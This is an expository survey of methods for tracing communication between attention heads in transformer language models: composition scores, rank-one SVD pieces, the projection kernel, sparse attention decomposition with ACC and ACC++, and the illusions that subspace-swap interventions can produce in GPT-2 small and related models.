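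"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" at first reported only one kind of connection between heads in a two-layer model without MLPs, key composition from a previous-token head to several induction heads. A correction later described a bug in the code, which had reordered the matrices in the product to save time. Reordering them this way preserves the trace but can change the Frobenius norm, which the code was using to measure composition. The computed norm was high only if the later head's queries also read the same directions as the earlier head's values. Induction heads meet this condition because they compare the current token with a copied one, so the bug made induction stand out and hid other connections. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

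### Splitting a head into rank-one pieces

Merullo and colleagues tested the composition score of whole heads on connections in GPT-2 small that earlier circuit research had established. Those pairs of heads didn't reliably score higher than pairs of one known head and one random head.

They then used the SVD to split one head of each pair into its 64 rank-one pieces and computed a separate score for each piece with the other head. They number the pieces from zero in order of strength, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest piece of head 8.6. The score of an OV piece that writes along u_k is

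‖W² u_k‖ / ‖W²‖,

because its strength σ_k appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. A weak piece can therefore score as high as a strong one.

A head's squared score is the average of its pieces' squared scores, weighted by σ_k². Suppose that all pieces are equally strong, 63 of them score 0.036, as random ones would, and one scores 0.2. The whole head then scores 0.044, which is hard to tell from noise, even though one piece scores more than five times as high as the others. If the important piece is also weaker than most, it raises the head's score even less.

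Merullo and colleagues found much the same. Piece 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average piece of its head with the QK matrix of name mover 9.9. The highest of 64 random, normally distributed values is typically a little over two standard deviations above the mean. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant piece each. Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, which stood out in value composition with the inhibition heads. On long sequences of random tokens with some repeats, the amounts along these two directions separated repeated tokens from the rest fairly well.

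No such piece stood out in the test of key composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. One possible reason is that the inhibition heads only have to signal which of two names to avoid, while a previous-token head has to pass on which of thousands of tokens came before. That information would need many directions, so no single piece would dominate.

### Testing the pieces

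To test whether the model uses the dominant pieces, Merullo and colleagues set the singular value of one piece at a time to zero, rebuilt the head's weights and ran the model on the sentences about Mary and John. They measured an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. The score is 1 if all the attention goes to "Mary" and −1 if it all goes to the first "John". Deleting the piece with the highest composition score reduced the inhibition score by 7–14%, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect.

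Those are modest effects, but each comes from one of 64 pieces in one of four inhibition heads. A second test kept one piece in each inhibition head and deleted the other 63. Keeping the piece with the highest composition score reduced the inhibition score from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping the strongest piece reduced it to 0.04. So the pieces with the highest composition scores carry a good part of the signal, far more than the strongest pieces do.

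A rank-one piece can only write multiples of one vector, which makes it easy to control. Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the vector that piece 8.10.1 writes. The sign of the multiple determined whether head 9.9 avoided the first or the second name in the sentence, regardless of which was the right answer. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained no information about the names in the prompt, so it acts as a signal about position. This agrees with the earlier finding that position matters more than the name itself. Intervening in the same way on random heads and on pieces with other functions didn't have this effect.

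For the duplicate-token head, the researchers added vectors from the plane of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 to the residual stream at one of the names, just before the inhibition heads. This also changed which name head 9.9 avoided. Interventions on a subspace can create effects that the model doesn't normally produce, and they checked for this separately.

In ordinary web text, the same heads attend mostly within lists and in other places where the next word shouldn't repeat an earlier one. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", for example, they attend to the items already mentioned.

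### Recalling an item from a list

If the inhibition heads handle lists in general, they should need to distinguish more than two positions. Merullo and colleagues tested this with their Laundry List task. The first sentence of each prompt lists N objects to buy. The second repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. They wrote 250 prompts for each N from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small does worse as the list grows and tends to name the last object whether or not that is correct.

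Varying a single piece was no longer enough, because it could move head 9.9's attention to the first or last object but not to each of those in between. The researchers varied three pieces together, one from each of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. (The paper gives the third as 8.6.10, which looks like a misprint for a piece of head 8.10.) They set each piece's output to values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, which gives 9,261 combinations. For each combination, they ran the whole dataset and recorded which object in the list head 9.9 attended to most.

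The three-dimensional space divides into regions by position in the list. One region is for the first object, one is for the last, and each additional object adds a wedge between them. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges become small and start to break up.

Setting the three pieces to a point in the correct object's region raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, which the unmodified model reaches with four. In general, the modified model did about as well with N objects as the original did with half as many, though the gains shrank for long lists.

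The researchers chose each point using the position of the correct answer, so the model no longer had to work it out. The gain shows that head 9.9 can follow the signal when the signal is right. It also suggests that the model's errors have two causes. With four objects, the unmodified model's accuracy has already fallen to about 51%, even though the regions are still large and orderly. Crowding can't explain those errors, so the model more likely sets the signal to the wrong place. Crowding can explain why even a well-chosen signal helps less with long lists. Merullo and colleagues also believe that the model can't move through this space well enough by itself.

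Larger models also get worse as the list grows, but more slowly. Pythia-6.9B still does well with up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether scale can solve the problem, and they don't know whether larger models use the same mechanism.

The researchers did find a similar channel in Pythia-160m, which uses rotary position encoding. Inhibition head 6.6 sends its signal to mover head 9.5 mainly through one piece, 6.6.2. They didn't compute query or key composition there because rotary encoding prevents a clean calculation of the QK matrix. Value composition doesn't involve that matrix, and it showed a strong connection from an induction head to 6.6.2. The researchers also tested copies of the model that Pythia's developers had published from earlier stages of training. Adding the final version of 6.6.2 to these copies strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened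 inhibition.

### Looking for unknown connections

In these tests, the researchers already knew which heads were connected. Merullo and colleagues also tried to find a circuit from the weights alone. Starting from inhibition piece 7.9.6, they scored the heads that could write to it and the heads that could read from it. The members of the indirect-object circuit stood out more clearly than with whole-head scores, but the researchers judged this by eye and started from a piece they already knew was important.

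In a search for other heads that connect to the QK matrix of head 9.9, the piece with the highest score of all was 8.3.0. It belongs to head 8.3, which earlier circuit research had not linked to head 9.9. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. In prompts such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave the noun about 35% of its attention if the noun suited the verb and about 5% if it didn't.

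The effect on head 9.9 was small despite the high composition score. When a large multiple of the vector that 8.3.0 writes was added, head 9.9's attention to the token that head 8.3 attended to rose from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect varied between examples. On the sentences about Mary and John, deleting 8.3.0 reduced the inhibition score by less than 0.01. A high composition score therefore shows that a connection is possible, but not how much the model relies on it for a given text.

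### Comparing subspaces by their angles

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, address the noise differently. They keep heads whole but ignore the singular values, so that every direction in a subspace counts equally. For queries, their projection kernel compares only W_O¹, which the earlier head uses to write to the residual stream, and W_Q², which the later head uses to read from it. The composition score also includes the earlier head's value matrix and the later head's key matrix.

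The method compares two subspaces by their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions that are perpendicular to the first pair, and so on, until each subspace has run out of directions. To compute them, put perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces into the columns of matrices U and U′. The singular values of UᵀU′ are the cosines of the angles, and the projection kernel (PK) is the sum of their squares:

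PK = cos² θ_1 + cos² θ_2 + … + cos² θ_m = ‖UᵀU′‖²,

where m is the dimension of each subspace, 64 for heads in GPT-2 small.

A floor and an upright wall share the line where they meet, so their first angle is 0 degrees. The second is 90 degrees, so PK = 1 + 0 = 1. If the wall leans to 60 degrees from the floor, PK rises to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. When each subspace is spanned by coordinate axes, PK is the number of axes they share. PK ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to m for identical ones.

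Replacing each weight matrix with the orthogonal projection onto its subspace sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. PK also equals (m × s)², where s is the composition score after this replacement. Identical subspaces in GPT-2 small have a PK of 64, which corresponds to the composition score of 0.125 calculated above.

For random subspaces, Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an approximate normal distribution with

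mean = m²/d and variance = 2m²(d − m)² / (d²(d − 1)(d + 2)),

where d is the width of the stream. For GPT-2 small, the mean is 5.33 and the standard deviation only about 0.11. When they compared matrices of the same type, such as two heads' query matrices, the average PK was 7.65, more than 20 standard deviations above the random mean. By this standard almost any pair would look related, perhaps because all heads favour some directions of the stream over others. Yamagiwa and colleagues advise caution in using the random distribution for significance tests, since even the type of pairing that comes closest to it has a noticeably different spread.

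The baseline is more useful for comparing types of pairing. PK differs strongly from random between an earlier head's output matrix and a later head's query, key or value matrix, where information can flow from one to the other. It is close to random between an earlier head's value matrix and a later head's output matrix, where no information can flow. This is good evidence that the overlaps reflect information passing between heads and not just a general tendency to use certain directions.

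### What the projection kernel recovers

Yamagiwa and colleagues computed both scores for all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small. The rank correlations between the scores were between 0.84 and 0.89 over all pairs, but between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% by either score. Some drop is expected, because selecting pairs that are high on at least one score lowers the correlation. But the highest-ranked pairs are the ones researchers would investigate, and the two methods rank those pairs differently.

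To compare the answers, they took the 20 highest-scoring links for each of queries, keys and values (60 in total) and counted how many involved the 36 heads with a known role, most of which are from the indirect-object circuit. The last column shows the approximate count expected for random links.

| | Projection kernel | Composition score | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads have a known role | 18 | 3 | 4 |
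| At least one head has a known role | 42 | 20 | 26 |

The composition score does no better than chance here. For example, it misses the links from inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of name mover 9.6 and of two backup name movers, which copy the name when the main ones fail. The projection kernel ranks all three links in its top 20. It also finds more links from previous-token heads, such as 4.11, to the keys of induction heads. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the projection kernel was high for the links from both main previous-token heads to the main induction head, while the composition score was high for only one.

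The key composition that Merullo and colleagues couldn't find in single pieces therefore appears when all directions are counted together. This fits the idea that previous-token heads spread their signal over many dimensions.

In BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the projection kernel also ranked known heads higher on average than the composition score did. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the known heads come first.

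| Model | Type of link | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| | Keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| | Values | 0.289 | 0.215 |
| BLOOM-560M | Queries | 0.358 | 0.151 |
| | Keys | 0.283 | 0.157 |
| | Values | 0.164 | 0.114 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Queries | 0.247 | 0.140 |
| | Keys | 0.369 | 0.275 |
| | Values | 0.137 | 0.156 |

A method scores well on this test if it finds heads with a known role, whether or not the two heads in a pair communicate. It may also lose points for finding real connections that nobody has studied yet, as Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge. For values in GPT-2 small, two general measures of similarity between matrices scored 0.409 and 0.428, higher than the projection kernel.

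The list of links is also weakest for values. Only one of the top 20 value links joins two heads with known roles, and it isn't the link from head 3.0 to head 7.9 that Merullo and colleagues found by splitting head 3.0 into rank-one pieces. That link uses two directions, and each direction can add at most 1 to the projection kernel, so a narrow channel hardly changes the total, however important it is. Rank-one pieces are better for finding messages that need one or two dimensions, and the projection kernel is better for messages spread over many.

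Many of the top value links lead to head 4.7, which has no known role in the indirect-object circuit. It also has high scores with the keys of many later heads. On sequences of random tokens, it gave an average of 36% of its attention to the current token, a high share for a head beyond the first layers. Yamagiwa and colleagues call it an identity head and suggest that it relays information from earlier heads to later ones at the same token. But later heads can already read that information from the residual stream, and the researchers leave open what head 4.7 adds.

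Like the singular values of a single head, the two scores don't measure how much of each direction a text contains, so the directions two heads share may barely appear in that text.

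## Tracing the directions behind one attention score

Explaining a particular attention score requires activations as well as weights. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) first look for the few directions that produced the score, then for the earlier heads that wrote along them. They point out that checking which earlier heads wrote anything into the later head's read subspaces barely narrows the search, because most write at least a little there.

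### The zero-sum rule

In GPT-2 small, the SVD of a head's QK matrix (biases included) splits the score s_ij into 64 terms, σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j). Typically, a few terms are large and positive, while the rest are a mix of positive and negative terms that roughly cancel. Franco and Crovella treat the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise and keep the others. To find this set, they sort the terms from lowest to highest and add them until the next term would push the total above zero.

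Suppose the score is 9, the sum of six terms: 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Adding the terms from the smallest up gives running totals of −1, −1.5, −1 and 0. Adding the 3 would make the total positive, so we drop the last four terms and keep the 6 and the 3, which add up to the full score. In other cases the kept terms can add up to somewhat more than the score, because the dropped terms may have a negative sum.

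Using this rule means assuming that terms which cancel don't matter. If three directions contribute 9, 5 and −5, the rule keeps only the 9, although the head may have detected two strong properties with opposite effects on the score. Franco and Crovella acknowledge that large negative terms help determine when a head does not attend to a token, and that their tracing ignores them. The rule would keep no terms for a score of zero or less, so one has to reverse the signs first.

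### How many directions survive

The study ran GPT-2 small on 256 indirect-object prompts of 14 to 20 tokens. It traced only heads that gave more than half of their attention to one source token, and it excluded attention to the first token, which heads tend to attend to when they have nothing to move. The rule typically kept 20 or fewer of the 64 directions, and often just two or three. It also kept few directions on short passages of ordinary text.

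The four heads they plotted differ in ways that fit their roles.

| Head | Role | Directions kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | A broad set |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | Mainly one |
| 8.6 | Inhibition | About six, much the same in every prompt |
| 9.9 | Name mover | A larger set, of which 12 recur at least 100 times |

Head 3.0 has to compare whole names to detect a repeat, but Merullo and colleagues found that two directions carry much of the signal it sends to the inhibition heads. Head 4.11 seems to do the opposite, needing one direction to find the previous token and probably many to pass on which token that was.

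### Why the scores are sparse

Part of the sparsity comes from the rule. Suppose the 64 terms were independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum would have a standard deviation of 8, so a score of 8 would be unremarkable. The five largest of 64 such numbers are typically about 2.3, 2.0, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5, which already add up to 9.1. The rule would therefore keep only about five terms, even though no direction is special. Measuring how much the SVD contributes would require repeating the count with other bases for the same 64 dimensions. Franco and Crovella compare the kept directions with all 64 and with random discarded ones, but not with another basis.

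The SVD should beat chance if training aligns a head's singular vectors with the vectors the head has to recognize. Suppose a head has to attend whenever the destination vector is x and the source vector is y. Among all rank-one matrices of a given Frobenius norm, the positive multiple of x yᵀ gives this pair the highest score, so training may build a singular pair with u along x and v along y. If the head has to recognize several such pairs, and the x's are perpendicular to one another and so are the y's, each can have its own singular pair, and its score then has a single large term. The toy model in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* is close to this case, and its singular vectors line up with its features during training.

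Franco and Crovella expect features in real models to be only nearly perpendicular, and each feature to spread over a few singular directions. The head could then recognize more than 64 features, but a sparse score would no longer mean that its directions are features. For the earlier QK matrix f f^T + g g^T, with f and g at 60 degrees, the score is 1.25 when both tokens have the vector f. The direction of f + g contributes 1.125 of that, or 90%, even though it mixes a feature that is present with one that isn't.

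### From directions to a graph

Once the kept directions are known, one can project the output of every earlier head onto them. If an earlier head added the vector o to the destination token, its contribution is

Σ √σ_k (u_k · o), summed over the kept directions,

with the sign of each u_k chosen so that the destination has a positive amount of it. For what the head added to the source token, v_k replaces u_k. The square root divides the strength evenly between the two tokens, and o first gets the same rescaling that layer normalization applies to the token's whole vector.

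This contribution is only an estimate of the effect on the score. Suppose two kept directions both have strength 4, and the source has 5 along v_1 and 1 along v_2. A head that writes 1 along u_1 raises the score by 4 × 1 × 5 = 20, and a head that writes 1 along u_2 raises it by 4. The formula gives both heads a contribution of 2.

For each token, Franco and Crovella keep the smallest set of earlier heads that accounts for at least 70% of the total contribution. If one of these heads attends mostly to a single token, they trace its score in the same way, and they repeat this back towards the first layer. The result is a graph of which heads influenced which others, and through which token. Building the graph takes one forward pass per prompt, whereas the usual method reruns the model many times with activations from altered prompts.

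The trace started from name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Projecting the contributions to 9.9 at the final "to" onto the kept directions singled out inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6. With all 64 directions, many unrelated heads scored just as high. The most frequent connections over the 256 prompts joined 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit that a trace from these name movers could reach. The trace also found heads that earlier work on the task had not discussed, such as head 2.8, which attends to the verb ("gave") and feeds heads 4.11 and 8.6.

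### Testing the connections

To test a connection, Franco and Crovella took the part of the earlier head's output that lies in the kept directions and either subtracted it (ablation) or added it a second time (boosting). They did this either globally, by changing the earlier head's output so that every later component could respond, or locally, by changing only the later head's input. As a control, they used the same number of directions drawn at random from those the rule had discarded.

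With some exceptions, ablation lowered the model's preference for the indirect object and boosting raised it. Connections with larger contributions generally had larger effects. The edits were small, with a cosine generally above 0.999 between the residual vectors before and after a local intervention, so the effects probably didn't come from pushing the model into unnatural states. The control matches the number of directions but, as far as reported, not the size of the change, which makes it a weaker test than it appears.

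Head 9.6 was an exception. Local ablation of its inputs lowered its attention scores, as intended, but raised the model's preference for the right name. Global ablation of the same signals lowered that preference. So the trace had correctly identified what makes 9.6 attend to the name, but the head's attention apparently didn't help the model choose the right name the way its role as a name mover suggests.

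Intervening on several connections at once gave a rough check of the graph's shape. The effects were often additive when the connections were on parallel paths, but often not when one connection fed the next, as expected if the second carries what the first delivers.

### Attention relative to the other tokens

The zero-sum rule looks at one source at a time, although attention depends on differences between sources. Suppose a name mover has one direction for "is a name" and another for "is a repeated name":

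| Term of the score | "Mary" | "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Is a name | 40 | 40 |
| Is a repeated name | 0 | −24 |
| Total | 40 | 16 |

After division by 8, the scores are 5 and 2, and "Mary" gets 95% of the attention. The zero-sum rule attributes the score of "Mary" to the name direction alone, which raises both names' scores equally. It omits the repetition direction, which contributes nothing to the score of "Mary" but accounts for the difference between the two scores.

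Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, changed the method to deal with such comparisons. They look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that, if those components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended to the token. They call this the attention-causal communication (ACC) problem. Franco and Crovella's poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* gives their replacement for the softmax, relative attention, which is the source's score minus the average score of all other sources:

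c_ij = s_ij − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{l≠j} s_il,

where n is the number of tokens the destination can attend to. Since c_ij is linear in the sources, it splits over singular directions just as the score does. One only has to replace x_j by x_j minus the average of the other source vectors. In the example, the name direction now contributes 40 − 40 = 0 and the repetition direction 0 − (−24) = 24. ACC keeps the smallest set of directions that adds up to the total relative attention, then the smallest set of component outputs that does so within those directions.

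If a token gets more than an equal share of attention, 1/n, its relative attention is positive. Its exponentiated score is above the average exponentiated score, and because the exponential function is convex, its score must also be above the average score. But a token with positive relative attention can still get less than 1/n. With scaled scores of 3, 6 and −9, the first token is 4.5 above the average of the other two but gets less than 5% of the attention, because the third token's low score pulls that average down while the second token gets most of the attention.

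Franco and Crovella again found very low-dimensional subspaces, and intervening on them changed the model's performance. They also traced attention to the first token, which the 2024 study had left out. They attribute this pattern, known as an attention sink, to what they call control signals. They illustrate these signals at the source token in GPT-2 small and at the destination token in Gemma-2 2B.

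### Removing signals until attention drops

Franco, Tassis and colleagues replaced the average with the softmax itself in their method, ACC++ (*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, February 2026).

1. Choose a head, a destination and a source, and decide whether to explain the query or the keys.
2. Split the residual vector into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output along the head's singular directions. Each pairing of a component with a direction is a candidate signal. For head 9.9, the 108 earlier heads, 9 MLPs and the embedding give 118 × 64 = 7,552 candidates.
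3. Compute what each candidate adds to the score of every source, not just the chosen one.
4. Scale all the scores up from zero to their real values, and add up each candidate's effect on the chosen attention weight along the way. (This technique is called integrated gradients.)
5. Remove the candidates with the most credit, one at a time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

If candidate m adds C_mj to the scaled score of source j, its credit is

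∫ p_j(t) [C_mj − Σ_l p_l(t) C_ml] dt, for t from 0 to 1,

where p_l(t) is the attention to source l when all scores are multiplied by t. The bracket compares what the candidate adds to the chosen source with what it adds to the average source, weighted by attention. A strong rival therefore counts for more than a weak one. A candidate that adds the same amount to every source gets no credit, and all the credits together equal the attention weight minus 1/n. For "Mary" and "John", the name direction gets 0 and the repetition direction gets 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

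When explaining keys, ACC++ has to remove a candidate from all the sources at once, because in this example the signal that sends attention to "Mary" is at "John".

The threshold in the indirect-object experiments is 2.5/n, or about 16% for the last of 16 tokens. Franco and colleagues chose it from the point where the distribution of attention weights bends, and they note that a lower threshold gives a larger graph. Removing candidates in a fixed order doesn't guarantee the smallest set, because the credits don't change as candidates are removed.

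The comparison of ACC++ with ACC covered GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B on the indirect-object, greater-than and pronoun tasks, except that Gemma was not tested on greater-than. Most ACC++ signals used a single singular direction, and its graphs had fewer components and connections than ACC's, while agreement with published circuits stayed about the same. The single direction isn't comparable with the two to 20 directions in the 2024 study, which counted all the directions behind a score. The ACC++ figure covers only one component's signal, and a head can receive several signals along different directions.

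### Models with rotary encoding

For Pythia and Gemma-2, which use rotary encoding, ACC decomposed a separate QK matrix for each distance between tokens. ACC++ needs only one SVD per head because it moves the rotation into the input. Let W_Q⁺ be the pseudoinverse of W_Q, with W_Q W_Q⁺ = I, and define

x_i′ = W_Q⁺ R_i W_Q x_i.

Then W_Q x_i′ = R_i W_Q x_i, so the unrotated matrix turns the modified vector into the rotated query. The same construction for keys gives x_j′, and the score becomes x_i′^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j′. This requires that W_Q and W_K have full rank and don't shrink any direction too much. Franco and colleagues checked that the largest singular value was always less than 1,000 times the smallest.

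This simplifies the computation, but the singular directions that contribute to a score can now depend on the tokens' positions in the text. In the two-dimensional head from the section on singular directions, W_Q and W_K both multiply the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 1, so the singular strengths are 4 and 1. If the rotated query and key are both (1, 0), the modified vectors are both (0.5, 0), and the whole score of 1 comes from the first pair of directions (4 × 0.5 × 0.5). If words inserted at the start of the text rotate the query and key by a further 90 degrees, both become (0, 1). The score is still 1, but all of it now comes from the second pair, so a trace would list a different direction for the same comparison.

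### Different circuits for different prompts

ACC++ gives a circuit for each prompt, so it can be used to check whether a task has a single circuit. Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 indirect-object prompts, with 15 different wordings and two name orders. The indirect object comes first in ABBA prompts, such as the one about Mary and John, and the subject comes first in BABA prompts. The researchers traced every prompt that the model answered correctly and described each circuit as a set of connections labelled with their singular directions. The distance between two circuits is one minus the fraction of their distinct labelled connections that appear in both. For example, two circuits with 40 connections each, 20 of them shared, have 60 distinct connections, so their distance is 1 − 20/60, or about 0.67.

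| Model | How the circuits group |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Two clear groups, ABBA and BABA |
| Pythia-160M | Many smaller groups, mostly by wording |
| Gemma-2 2B | Some tendency to separate ABBA from BABA, with no clean split |

Franco and colleagues conclude that none of the models has a single circuit for the task. The evidence is good for GPT-2 small. For Pythia, some of the grouping by wording could come from rotary encoding, because different wordings put the names at different positions, which can change the direction labels without changing the computation. The groups were less distinct when the researchers left out these labels. They also compared two Pythia wordings and found mostly the same heads with closely matching signals.

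In GPT-2 small, the signals that head 9.9 receives for the two name orders are very different and have a negative cosine. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that an automatic procedure labels as the second item in a parallel pair, and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to". In the ABBA example, the labels are vaguer and concern parallel or repeated structure. The negative cosine fits the earlier experiments with head 8.10, in which reversing the sign of one vector made head 9.9 avoid the other name. Some of the difference between the two circuits may therefore come from one mechanism whose signal changes sign. A sign change can't explain all of the difference, because it would leave the list of connections and directions the same.

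The labels are tentative because language models wrote and judged them without human checks. One model wrote each label after seeing the 40 passages in which the signal was strongest. In the large-scale test, another model judged whether the label fitted the top passages better than random ones. For the "second item" signal, many of the strongest passages are code or formulas containing items such as the 2 in "a2" after "a1". This supports reading the signal as a general notion of being second.

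The researchers also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order, then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and distance in the language family tree. This result is weak because four languages give only six pairs, but Gemma-2 2B showed the same pattern (0.84).

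### What a trace of scores leaves out

All three methods explain where a head attends but not what it moves. In the indirect-object circuit, head 3.0 writes information about the repeat at the second "John", and head 7.9 attends from "to" to that token and copies the information. A trace of 7.9's score shows what made it attend to "John", so it includes head 3.0 only if 3.0's output also affects 7.9's queries or keys. A graph can therefore explain every attention score in it correctly and still omit the link from 3.0 to 7.9's values, which Merullo and colleagues found in the weights.

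The missing step is also linear once the attention weights are fixed. Suppose head 9.9 reads direction u in its query. The amount of u that head 7.9 copies from source j is, before the attention weight and the normalization factor,

u · (W_O W_V x_j) = (W_V^T W_O^T u) · x_j,

with the matrices of head 7.9. The vector W_V^T W_O^T u is thus the direction to look for at "John", and one can divide x_j among earlier components as before. MLPs are harder, because their response isn't linear. ACC++ can identify an MLP as the component that wrote a signal, but it doesn't trace what caused the MLP to write it.

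## When a subspace or a single head is the wrong unit

Researchers use a trace or a decomposition to form a hypothesis about which directions a head uses. They usually test it with a subspace intervention, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along those directions.

### Swapping part of an activation

Run the model on prompt A and store the activation x_A at some point in the network. Then run it on prompt B and, at the same point, replace x_B by

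x_B + U U^T (x_A − x_B),

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. For a single direction v, this is x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B) v. Everything perpendicular to the subspace stays as it was on B. If the prompts differ in one property and the subspace carries that property, the model should now behave as if B had A's value.

The result of a subspace swap means little without two comparisons. The first is with swaps of random subspaces of the same size, which Lee and colleagues used in Llama heads. This is a weak control because two prompts usually differ very little along a random direction, so the random swap can fail simply by changing almost nothing. A direction chosen because the prompts differ along it may hold most of the difference. The second comparison is with a swap of the whole activation. If that has little effect but swapping a small part of the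 activation has a large one, the small part probably doesn't do in normal runs what it does in the experiment.

A successful swap shows that setting the subspace is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour that way. A failed swap isn't conclusive either. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the model may also store the feature elsewhere, or other components may take over.

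They worked with pairs of indirect-object prompts that differ only in name order, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and its copy with "John and Mary". In the copy, the inhibition heads signal that the first name is the one to avoid. Moving that signal into the original prompt should make the model avoid "Mary" and answer "John". Let D be the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The fractional logit difference decrease is

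1 − D_after / D_before.

It is 0% if the swap changes nothing, 100% if the two names become equally likely, and more than 100% if the wrong name becomes the more likely one. In GPT-2 small, D averages about 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name.

Interchange accuracy is a stricter measure: the share of swaps after which the model predicts the wrong name. In general, it measures how often the network's output matches a simple causal model's output after the same change. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that this measure assumes different variables occupy separate activations, which may not hold in real networks. If two features overlap, swapping one also changes the other a little.

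### How a swap can create its own effect

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b. The first, a, is −1 or 1 depending on the name in the prompt, and no later component reads it. The second, b, is always zero, and a later component reads it to produce the model's output, which equals b. We run the model on a prompt with a = −1 and swap in the activation from a prompt with a = 1.

| What we swap | Activation afterwards | Output |
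|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinate a | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinate b | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two prompts' activations have components −1/√2 and 1/√2 along (1, 1)/√2. The difference is √2, so swapping the second prompt's component into the first adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the first prompt's activation. This sets the second coordinate, b, to 1, a value it has on neither prompt. The output changes because of b, even though the difference between the prompts came from the first coordinate and the network doesn't connect the two.

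Makelov and colleagues call directions like *a* "causally disconnected" and directions like *b* "dormant". They call the result an interpretability illusion because the swap seems to locate a variable the model uses, but it actually opens a path the model doesn't normally use. They prove that, under these assumptions, giving the two directions equal weight produces the strongest effect.

High-dimensional activations have many disconnected directions. Most directions in the residual stream don't affect a head's queries, and two kinds of prompt will often differ along some of them. If one of these is combined with a direction that the head reads but that normally stays constant, swapping activations along the combined direction changes the head's queries.

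To detect this, Makelov and colleagues split the direction v into its components in the null space and row space of the next matrix, then repeat the swap along the row-space component alone. In the two-coordinate example, that component is b, and the effect disappears.

### The illusion in GPT-2 small

The layer-8 MLP of GPT-2 small sits between the inhibition heads and the name movers. Earlier circuit work found no significant contribution from it to the indirect-object task. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on its output.

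Makelov and colleagues searched these activations for a direction that carries name order. They used distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues that uses gradient descent to find a direction along which a swap produces the desired outputs. They ran the same search on the residual stream after layer 8. Their third candidate was the gradient direction, which is the direction in the stream that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. They made all swaps at the final "to".

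| What they swapped | Fractional logit difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Gradient direction in the stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |
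| Its row-space part | 106.5% | 40.6% |

In the MLP, swapping the activation along one direction removes almost half of the preference for the right name, but swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens that preference. Most of the one-direction effect vanishes when the null-space part of the direction is removed. The direction's two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal weights the theory predicts.

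The researchers tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so the directions didn't just fit a few prompts. The illusion also appeared with 100-dimensional subspaces. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction, and its effect was even stronger. A random matrix has learned nothing about names, so the search probably didn't locate something the MLP had learned to do.

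The directions in the residual stream pass both checks. Their row space is the combined read subspace of the three name movers' queries, which has 192 dimensions. The direction from the search has 91% of its length there and the gradient direction has 98%, compared with 50% for a random direction. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.78, although the search used only the model's outputs and the gradient used only the name movers' attention. The row-space check requires knowing which heads matter, because the later heads together read every dimension of the stream and no direction would count as disconnected from all of them.

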